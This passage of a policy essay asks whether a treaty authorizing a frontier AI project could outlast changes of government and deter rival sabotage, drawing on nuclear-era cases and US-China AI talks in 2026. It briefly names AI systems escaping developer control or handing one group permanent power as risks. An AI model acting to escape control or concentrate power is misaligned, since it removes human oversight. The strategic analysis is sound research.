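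Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bomb material. Republicans hostile to the deal won control of Congress a few weeks after it was signed. Oil shipments often came late, and the reactors fell years behind schedule, while North Korea secretly began pursuing uranium enrichment. President George W. Bush's officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, the oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The change of government in Washington probably hastened the deal's collapse, but both sides had stopped fully complying before Bush took office.

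North Korea then left the NPT without any change of government. Kim Jong Il had led the country since 1994. The treaty requires three months' notice and an explanation of the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardized the state's supreme interests. North Korea had given notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect, so in January 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no provision for pausing one, and other governments have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

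The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles so that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could hope to attack and then shield itself from retaliation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* explains that the treaty had a similar clause, which allowed withdrawal over extraordinary events with six months' notice. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) said on 13 December 2001 that he had given Russia formal notice. According to the Arms Control Association, the American note cited other states and groups that were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, not anything Russia had done. A host could likewise leave an AI treaty because of a project in a third country, even if its main rival had behaved well. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives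 challenged the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in court, but a judge dismissed the case.

Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the U.S. withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russian missiles could penetrate missile defences. His reaction is therefore a poor guide to how a government would respond if it expected to lose its independence to an AI project freed from agreed limits.

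The Iran deal was the easiest to leave. Nobody had signed it, and the Obama administration treated it as a political commitment. Obama had lifted some sanctions by executive order and suspended others through waivers lasting between 120 days and a year, so President Trump needed only to issue a new order and stop renewing the waivers. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* examines his authority to do this alone. He gave companies 90 or 180 days to wind down their business with Iran, but gave Iran no notice. Iran still kept to the deal's enrichment limits for more than a year, while European governments tried and failed to preserve its trade.

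### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes them as contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention, but not the IAEA or any body devoted to AI.

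The legal change is smaller than the number 66 suggests. In Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), the law professor Jean Galbraith notes that most of the bodies are informal groups or offices within the UN, not treaties or independent organizations. The memorandum cites only the president's authority under the Constitution and American law, and it instructs officials to leave but does not itself end any membership. For UN bodies, it defines withdrawal as ceasing to participate or pay "to the extent permitted by law". The United States still owes its regular UN dues, on which it was already far behind.

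The most important entry is the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved by 92 votes to 0. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2026). It had stopped complying long before then. Carbon Brief reports that it had failed to submit its emissions data, stopped paying its share of the core budget, normally about 22 per cent, and sent no delegation to the 2025 summit. Private donors offered to cover the missing money. Donors could also pay an AI body's inspectors, but could not give them access to American data centres.

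In September 2026 the United States also gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, the Associated Press reported.

### Whether Senate consent makes an agreement last

In the table, the ratified treaties lasted at least 17 years and the other agreements at most eight. Six cases prove little, especially when all of them ended or are about to. Nyarko (2019) provides better evidence in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which compares how long different kinds of American agreements survived and finds that Senate-approved treaties last longer than executive agreements. His working paper attributes this to the fact that winning the Senate's consent is politically demanding, so a president who does it signals a stronger commitment.

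In a reply, Koremenos (2019) explains that Nyarko counts an agreement as ended when it drops out of the *Treaties in Force* series. This measure would miss a government that stayed in an agreement but stopped complying, as the United States did with the climate convention in 2025. The treaties may also last longer because the agreements presidents send to the Senate already have broad support. That possibility matters less to a rival, because 67 votes would still be good evidence of support in both parties. Winning those votes would be very hard while the American government rejects global control of AI.

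In the earlier model, the rival would drop its threat only if the builder's chance of keeping its guarantee of access exceeded two-thirds when attacking cost the rival 15, or a little over a quarter when it cost 18. If the guarantee has to survive five presidential elections, each with a 30 per cent chance of producing a government that abandons a political commitment, its chance of surviving is 17 per cent, which is too low in both cases. If Senate consent cut the chance of abandonment to 10 per cent per election, the guarantee would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving. The rival would then keep its threat at a cost of 15 but drop it at 18. These numbers are invented, but they show that a stronger legal form can change the rival's decision even if a later government could still abandon the guarantee.

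### How much warning a rival needs

After the United States gave notice that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, Russia had more warning than the six months the treaty required. American crews started building missile-defence facilities in Alaska in June 2002 and installed the first interceptor in July 2004. North Korea claimed it needed to give only a day's notice to leave the NPT, but it did not test a nuclear device until October 2006. In both cases, most of the warning came from the time it took to build the weapons.

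An AI project that leaves the treaty might give its rivals little time to respond. Suppose a rival needs nine months to decide what to do and regain access to the project's networks, and the project needs a year of unrestricted work after leaving to become decisive. With six months' notice, the rival has eighteen months. If automated research makes the work ten times faster, the year shrinks to about five weeks and the rival has just over seven months, which is too little. The notice period alone should therefore be long enough for the rival's whole response.

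The treaty should also freeze a departing state's project at its last approved stage and keep inspectors there until the notice expires. Otherwise, a laboratory that continued its licensed research for a year could be almost finished when the exit took effect. The state would have a serious objection, since it might be leaving to catch up with a secret project elsewhere. Members could agree to shorten the notice if inspectors confirmed such a project, but a government that believed it was losing a race might not wait for their decision.

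Rivals that doubt they will get enough warning will probably keep their means of sabotage ready while honouring the exemption. The builder may then find hostile software in its networks and be unable to tell whether a rival put it there as a precaution or is about to attack.

### Devices that might hold a successor

A long notice period can keep a country in an agreement until after an election. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but no country could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and the notice then ran for a year. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. President Biden rejoined, and the country was formally out for only 107 days. With a four-year notice period, voters would always choose a president before an exit took effect, and the winner could revoke the notice.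 However, long notice can keep a country in a treaty without making it comply. Trump had said at the start that the United States would stop carrying out the agreement. Drafters also have to close off other ways of leaving. The Congressional Research Service noted that the United States could have left the Paris Agreement within a year by leaving its parent treaty, the climate convention.

Climate negotiators can wait for the next American president. At the November 2026 summit, 18 members of the House of Representatives pressed for renewed cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The United States has also joined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, three times, and in 2025 it announced its third departure. But a rival of an AI project could not safely wait four years for the host country to return to the agreement, because the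 project might gain a decisive advantage in that time.

Domestic legislation is a stronger safeguard. A president can withdraw from an agreement without Congress but cannot repeal the law that implements it. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, as the defence treaty with Taiwan was ending, and American arms sales to Taiwan still rest on it. A law could likewise make it a crime for an American company to exceed the limits in its AI licence, whether or not the treaty survived. Its drafters would have to avoid broad presidential waivers like those in the Iran sanctions, and the automatic expiry found in the laws behind several trade agreements. The president would still control prosecutions. Congress could also forbid the president to withdraw from the treaty, as it did for NATO in a defence law for 2024. The president's authority to withdraw would then be at its weakest, but no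 court has ruled on such a ban.

Assets abroad and shared ownership have a mixed record of keeping new governments in agreements. Under the Agreed Framework, a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan spent about $1.5 billion on building reactors in North Korea before it gave up. Most of the money was South Korean, so the United States lost comparatively little by stopping. Investments discourage a new government from leaving an agreement only if its own country would lose them. Data centres in several countries would be harder to abandon if the American government had paid for them and could not replace them at home.

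Shared ownership helps only if the remaining members can continue the project after one leaves. A multilateral treaty does not end merely because one party leaves, and the climate convention will continue without the United States. The Iran deal formally survived the American exit, but Iran lost the sanctions relief it most wanted. If the United States left an AI consortium and kept the best model, the other members' shares might be worth very little.

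Firms and voters may defend an agreement if leaving it would take away benefits they already have. In 2017, when Trump considered leaving the North American Free Trade Agreement, farmers and manufacturers lobbied against withdrawal, and he renegotiated instead. Boeing's agreement to sell Iranian airlines aircraft worth about $20 billion did not keep the United States in the Iran deal. The farmers were already selling to Mexico and Canada, whereas Boeing had not delivered any aircraft to Iran. An AI treaty would therefore gain more defenders by lowering prices or opening markets early than by promising wealth after superintelligence. The leading laboratories might still lobby for withdrawal if the treaty's limits cost them more than they gained from it.

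### The objection to binding successors

Every mechanism that binds a future government also limits what voters can change. A government with a narrow majority could commit its country for decades to rules on a technology as important as frontier AI. Later voters might have good reasons to reject those rules, for example if they were badly designed or if the authorized project had become a danger to the people it was supposed to benefit. Galbraith wants a future administration to make the United States a more reliable partner, but she thinks this probably has to start at home, with a less partisan and more engaged Congress. Commitments with that kind of support would need fewer mechanisms to bind later governments.

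The objection that an agreement binds future governments applies at least as strongly to building superintelligence without an agreement. Voters can eventually get out of a treaty, but they may have no way to undo a system that has escaped control or given one group permanent power.

The treaty could make it easier to stop a project than to remove its limits. A new government could halt its project on its first day in office, since no rival would object. To remove the limits, it would have to give long notice, keep the inspectors and leave the project frozen until the notice expired. Later voters could still change the policy, but rivals would have time to respond. The host would lose part of its lead during that time, so a government elected on a promise to win the race would be the least willing to follow the procedure.

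## Whether legal status has protected facilities from attack

Even a durable authorization helps the builder only if it makes rivals less likely to attack. No authorized AI project exists, so the nearest evidence comes from nuclear facilities, some of which had a recognized legal status when other governments were considering bombing them.

### The test and why it is hard to apply

If legal status lowers the incentive to attack, states should have attacked facilities with that status less often than comparable facilities without it. For a nuclear site, legal status usually means that the host country belongs to the NPT and has placed the site under IAEA safeguards.

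States have rarely attacked nuclear sites, so there are few cases to study. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* identifies more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Many took place during ongoing wars, when the attacker may have had other motives. From 1984, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant at Bushehr despite an IAEA resolution against strikes on nuclear installations, but it was also bombing other Iranian industry.

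Legal programmes may also be less frightening to begin with. Suppose 40 countries have safeguarded programmes, 4 of which frighten an enemy capable of attacking, and 10 have unsafeguarded programmes, 8 of which do. If enemies attack a quarter of the programmes that frighten them, regardless of legal status, they will hit 1 of the 40 and 2 of the 10. Safeguards would then seem to cut the risk from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent even though they had no effect. The comparison could also understate how much safeguards protect, because a government that wants a bomb may join the treaty as cover. Iraq, Syria and Iran were members when other states bombed their nuclear sites, while India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty and still have them.

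Decisions not to attack are the hardest to count because governments rarely announce them. Archives and memoirs have revealed a few, and the table lists five from Fuhrmann's survey.

| Target | State that considered attacking | Status of the target | Why it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese nuclear sites, early 1960s | United States | No safeguards | Military cost |
| Y Plant, South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | No safeguards | United States would not help |
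| Kahuta enrichment plant, Pakistan, 1980s | India | No safeguards | Partly fear of condemnation |
| Yongbyon, North Korea, 1994 | United States | Inspectors had found irregularities | Military cost, then a negotiated freeze |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | United States | Hidden from the IAEA | Political cost |

None of the five targets had a sound legal status, yet the governments that considered attacking them held back. Indian officials feared that "the international community would condemn us" for bombing another country at all, even though no inspector had ever visited the plant. The UN Charter already gives every facility that much protection, so an AI authorization would matter only if it added more.

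### What predicted attacks from 1941 to 2000

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, partly addressed the counting problem by including attacks that states seriously considered as well as those they carried out. Their statistical analysis of the years 1941 to 2000 found such cases more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the country with the programme had a highly autocratic government, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The estimate for violent conflict was almost three times its standard error. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure, which rules out a slip in the calculation but does not check the list of cases.

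In an earlier version under the same title, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) report that neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred attackers. States were willing to accept substantial consequences if they thought a programme seriously threatened them. The summarized findings do not directly test the effect of legal status. They include no separate estimate for NPT membership or safeguards, and an attacker can expect some condemnation whatever it bombs.

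The earlier model of the threat can fit both this result and India's reasons for sparing Kahuta, although the two seem to conflict. If the rival expects to lose 200 from dominance instead of 100, attacking is worth 35 to it, and a legal penalty that increases what it loses by attacking from 15 to 18 does not change its decision. The same penalty could still change the decision in a closer case, but a statistical study of rare events might easily miss an effect that appears only in such cases.

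Fuhrmann gives an example that fits the statistical findings better than it fits any legal explanation. Israel never attacked Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was among the last governments to consider normal relations with Israel. He attributes Israel's restraint partly to the absence of a major war between the two countries. Algeria had built one of its reactors secretly with Chinese help, and had not yet joined the NPT when the reactor became public in 1991. Israel had by then bombed a reactor in Iraq that was under safeguards.

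Every strike in his survey on a state without nuclear weapons hit an undemocratic state. Russia broke this pattern in March 2022 when it shelled and seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power plant, which was under safeguards, although Russia was not trying to delay a Ukrainian bomb. An international body cannot change a builder's form of government or its past wars with its rivals, so it would have to reassure those rivals despite both.

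### Osirak

Iraq's Osirak reactor had about as good a legal position as a nuclear facility can have, but it was still attacked twice. France had supplied it for peaceful research. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and the IAEA had testified that the safeguards were working. Iranian aircraft slightly damaged the reactor in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War. On 7 June 1981, aircraft from Israel, which had not joined the treaty, destroyed the reactor before it could start operating and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

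Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built three, four or five bombs and the Israeli people would have been lost. Fuhrmann thinks safeguards could not remove this fear because Israel and Iraq had fought wars and Iraq continued to make hostile statements. Inspectors could confirm how Iraq was using the reactor in 1981 but could not predict how Iraq would use it in 1985, after gaining experience and perhaps expelling them. Similarly, a certificate that an AI project is keeping to its limits today could not assure a rival that the project would keep to them later.

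Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council strongly condemned it in *Resolution 487 (1981)* as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council called on Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats of attack, and to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. It described the raid as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system and considered Iraq entitled to redress. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour, according to the Council's voting record.

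The practical penalties were much milder. The resolution contained no sanctions, and Israel paid no compensation. The United States held back some F-16 fighters until August, and the IAEA suspended its technical assistance to Israel. Iraq's legal status gave other governments a simple reason to condemn the attack, but the added harm to Israel was far smaller than what Begin believed was at stake.

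After the raid, Iraq built up a secret enrichment programme that IAEA inspectors failed to discover before the 1991 Gulf War. Some historians argue that the raid encouraged this programme. If a rival sabotaged an inspected AI project, the builder would have a similar reason to hide the next one.

In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections that the Security Council had ordered after the Gulf War. Legal terms can protect a facility, but breaching them can also give another state a reason to attack it.

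### The Syrian reactor

Syria belonged to the NPT but was secretly building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but wrote in his memoirs that attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback". Israel itself destroyed the reactor that September, before it began operating.

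Contrary to expectations, few leaders condemned Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor, and the Security Council passed no resolution. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. In 2011 the IAEA Board found Syria in breach of its obligations for building the reactor in secret.

Secrecy explains some of the difference between the Council's unanimous vote in 1981 and the silence after Israel's raid on Syria, so the contrast is weaker evidence than it seems that legal status affects how other states respond. Israel did not admit the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so it could hardly ask for the redress the Council had thought Iraq deserved. A covert attack on an AI project might meet the same silence if the builder did not want to reveal what it had lost.

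Even if legal status explained the whole difference in reaction, it did not protect the lawful reactor, because Israel bombed both. Israel faced a stronger political backlash for attacking the lawful one and judged that backlash acceptable.

### Iran before, during and after the nuclear deal

Iran allows a comparison over time because the legal status of many of its nuclear sites changed greatly. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Investigators and journalists have attributed the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. Natanz was under IAEA safeguards and had inspectors, but it lacked international approval because the Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium.

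The 2015 nuclear deal came much closer to an authorization, since it let Iran enrich uranium within limits that the Council had endorsed. Between January 2016, when the limits took effect, and mid-2020, there was no publicly known destructive attack on an Iranian nuclear site, even though Israel's government bitterly opposed the deal. Israeli agents stole Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018. An exemption from sabotage would aim for roughly this pattern, in which attacks stop but espionage continues. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, and Iran blamed sabotage. By then the United States had left the deal, and Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for a year.

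These four and a half years are probably the best nuclear evidence that approval can protect a project from a hostile outsider, but they do not show that legal status itself protected Iran's programme. Iran had removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, so the programme became less dangerous as it became lawful. Israel would also have angered the United States by sabotaging an American agreement. In the earlier model, the deal both reduced the rival's expected loss and increased the penalty for attacking, and the record is not enough to separate the two effects.

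On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Israel said Iran was close to a bomb that would threaten its existence, and the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. Inspectors had been working at all three sites until the war.

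The finding did not start the war; Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. The finding may have softened the reaction, since governments that might have condemned an attack on a compliant country could point to Iran's breach. But the American position had changed more than the law had. In 1981 the United States voted to condemn Israel, whereas in 2025 it took part in the attack and could veto any condemnation.

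The Council warned in 1981 that attacks of this kind would damage the inspection system, and these strikes have done so. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 18 November 2026 that Iran had not accounted for its declared nuclear material or given access to it since June 2025, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but they have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about shortly before the war.

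Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said on 29 November that the International Atomic Energy Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). He claimed that the agency had supervised every Iranian facility, which is hard to reconcile with the uninspected plant at Isfahan. Anyone designing an AI authorization should still take his argument seriously, because a government that admits inspectors and is bombed anyway will probably not admit them again on the same terms.

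A wider war followed on 28 February 2026, according to the day count in The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 268*. A ceasefire in April ended the main American and Israeli campaign, Operation Epic Fury, but the United States struck missile, drone and radar sites in June (Sampson 2026, *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites*). In July it attacked on at least nine consecutive nights. Iranian state media, quoted in Naharnet's *US strikes hit civilian nuclear plant, kill one in northwest Iran* (2026), said only that the strikes probably hit the city of Bushehr, where the plant stands, so the article's headline is misleading.

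*U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that smaller American strikes have continued since September, mostly unannounced. The publicly described targets have been largely military, and the United States called the November strike on Qeshm self-defence, so these operations provide little evidence about whether legal status protects nuclear sites. That question may soon arise again. The American Conservative reported that in late November Trump said he wanted a permanent nuclear agreement, while Netanyahu was pressing him for major joint strikes.

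### The pledge between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan dealt with the risk more directly by promising not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Their agreement, signed on 31 December 1988 and in force since 27 January 1991, bars both countries from undertaking, encouraging or taking part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging these sites. According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, the ban covers reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material.

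India and Pakistan must give each other the latitude and longitude of their nuclear installations on 1 January every year, and report any change. They need not disclose what happens inside them. Diplomats hand over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, 2026). Their agreement provides no inspectors or other means of checking compliance, and each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete.

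India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year since 1992. In the summer of 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, they fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir, and they exchanged lists again the following January. In May 2025 they fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. Relations were still frozen when they made the latest exchange in January 2026, according to RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that it was the 35th exchange in a row.

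Neither India nor Pakistan is confirmed to have attacked the other's nuclear installations in either conflict. The 2025 fighting tested the pledge more severely. In 1999 India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir, so it spared almost everything in Pakistan, nuclear or not. In 2025 it hit air bases deep inside the country. The Indian air force denied rumours that it had also struck a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and the IAEA said no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation.

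The pledge probably did not cause much of this restraint. The two countries had also refrained from attacking each other's reactors in the 1971 war, before any pledge existed. In December 1985 their leaders agreed orally not to attack nuclear facilities, but Fuhrmann writes that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi still sought to destroy Kahuta in 1986 and 1987 in a joint operation with Israel. If both accounts are right, the oral agreement did not stop India from planning an attack.

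By the time the written agreement took effect, Pakistan could probably assemble a nuclear weapon. India has had to fear nuclear retaliation in every crisis since, and that fear would be enough to explain its restraint without the pledge. Bombing a working reactor could also spread radioactive material over both countries. Isolating the pledge's effect would require a crisis in which one side was tempted to attack a nuclear site and the other could not retaliate. India and Pakistan have had no such crisis since 1991.

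The agreement may still have helped in a smaller way. A commander who knows that a building is on the list cannot mistake it for an ordinary target, and a government accused of hitting one has a clear promise to reaffirm. Sharing the lists does little harm to security, because large reactors are easy to find anyway. But the owner of a secret installation has to either reveal it or leave it off the list, and an attacker could plausibly claim not to have known about an unlisted site. An AI agreement with a list would give builders the same reason to declare their projects.

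### What a multilateral body would add to a pledge

A direct pledge comes from the state that could attack, but a vote by an international body may not include any promise from that state. The IAEA could report that Osirak's safeguards were working, but Israel had never agreed to leave a safeguarded reactor alone. An AI authorization would therefore need each rival to pledge not to sabotage the project, either in the text or alongside it.

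A multilateral body can make a promise not to attack conditional. The agreement between India and Pakistan protects plants that make bomb material as fully as hospital reactors. Each country could accept this because it had, or would soon have, its own weapons. A rival that feared losing its independence to a superintelligence would be very unlikely to promise not to attack any foreign data centre, regardless of what its owner did there. It might promise to spare a project that stayed within agreed limits, but someone would have to monitor the project and decide whether the builder had broken them.

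A wider agreement could also bind third parties. The pledge bars India from taking part in an Israeli raid on a Pakistani plant, but it does not bind Israel. Five states would need ten separate pledges to cover every pair, while one treaty could cover them all.

However, a body that can confirm compliance can also report a breach. The IAEA Board voted that Iran was in breach just before Iran was attacked, whereas India and Pakistan have no board that could make such a finding against either of them.

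A mutual pledge not to attack facilities holds partly because each side has installations the other could hit in return. An exclusive mandate for an American project would weaken a Chinese pledge to spare it, because China would have no frontier laboratories for the United States to hit in return.

Sabotage of a training run is easier to hide than the bombing of a reactor. A pledge to spare AI projects would therefore also have to provide a way for the builder to ask its rival about a suspicious failure, and some reason to believe the answer.

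### The American and Chinese talks of late 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel that might eventually serve this purpose. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits. China's government confirmed the same arrangements but called the technology "AI" instead of "super intelligence", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said they would hold another exchange by the end of November.

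Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel in talks before the summit, later led the American side in developing the relationship. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue as a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related threats. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear at the start which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An AI system escaping its developer's control would be an obvious candidate, but using the channel would be much more awkward if one government suspected the other of sabotaging a training run.

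Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. He added that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

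The understanding rests largely on Bessent's account. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that China's foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor it.

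None of these accounts mentions a promise to spare the other country's AI projects. The Shenzhen understanding would not amount to such a promise, because a human officer could order a cyberattack on a foreign data centre without violating it. The incident channel could reduce the danger of an attack made in error, for instance if one side mistook an accident for sabotage, but it does not prevent a deliberate attack.

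Military contacts have grown at the same time. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that Trump and Xi would meet within days for a fourth time that year. Officials from the two defence ministries had met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The two militaries were also trying to complete a memorandum on preventing accidents, though disagreements within the American government had slowed the work. A joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders covered nuclear risks, energy supplies, UN reform and the powers of international courts. The newspaper's summary of the statement does not mention AI.
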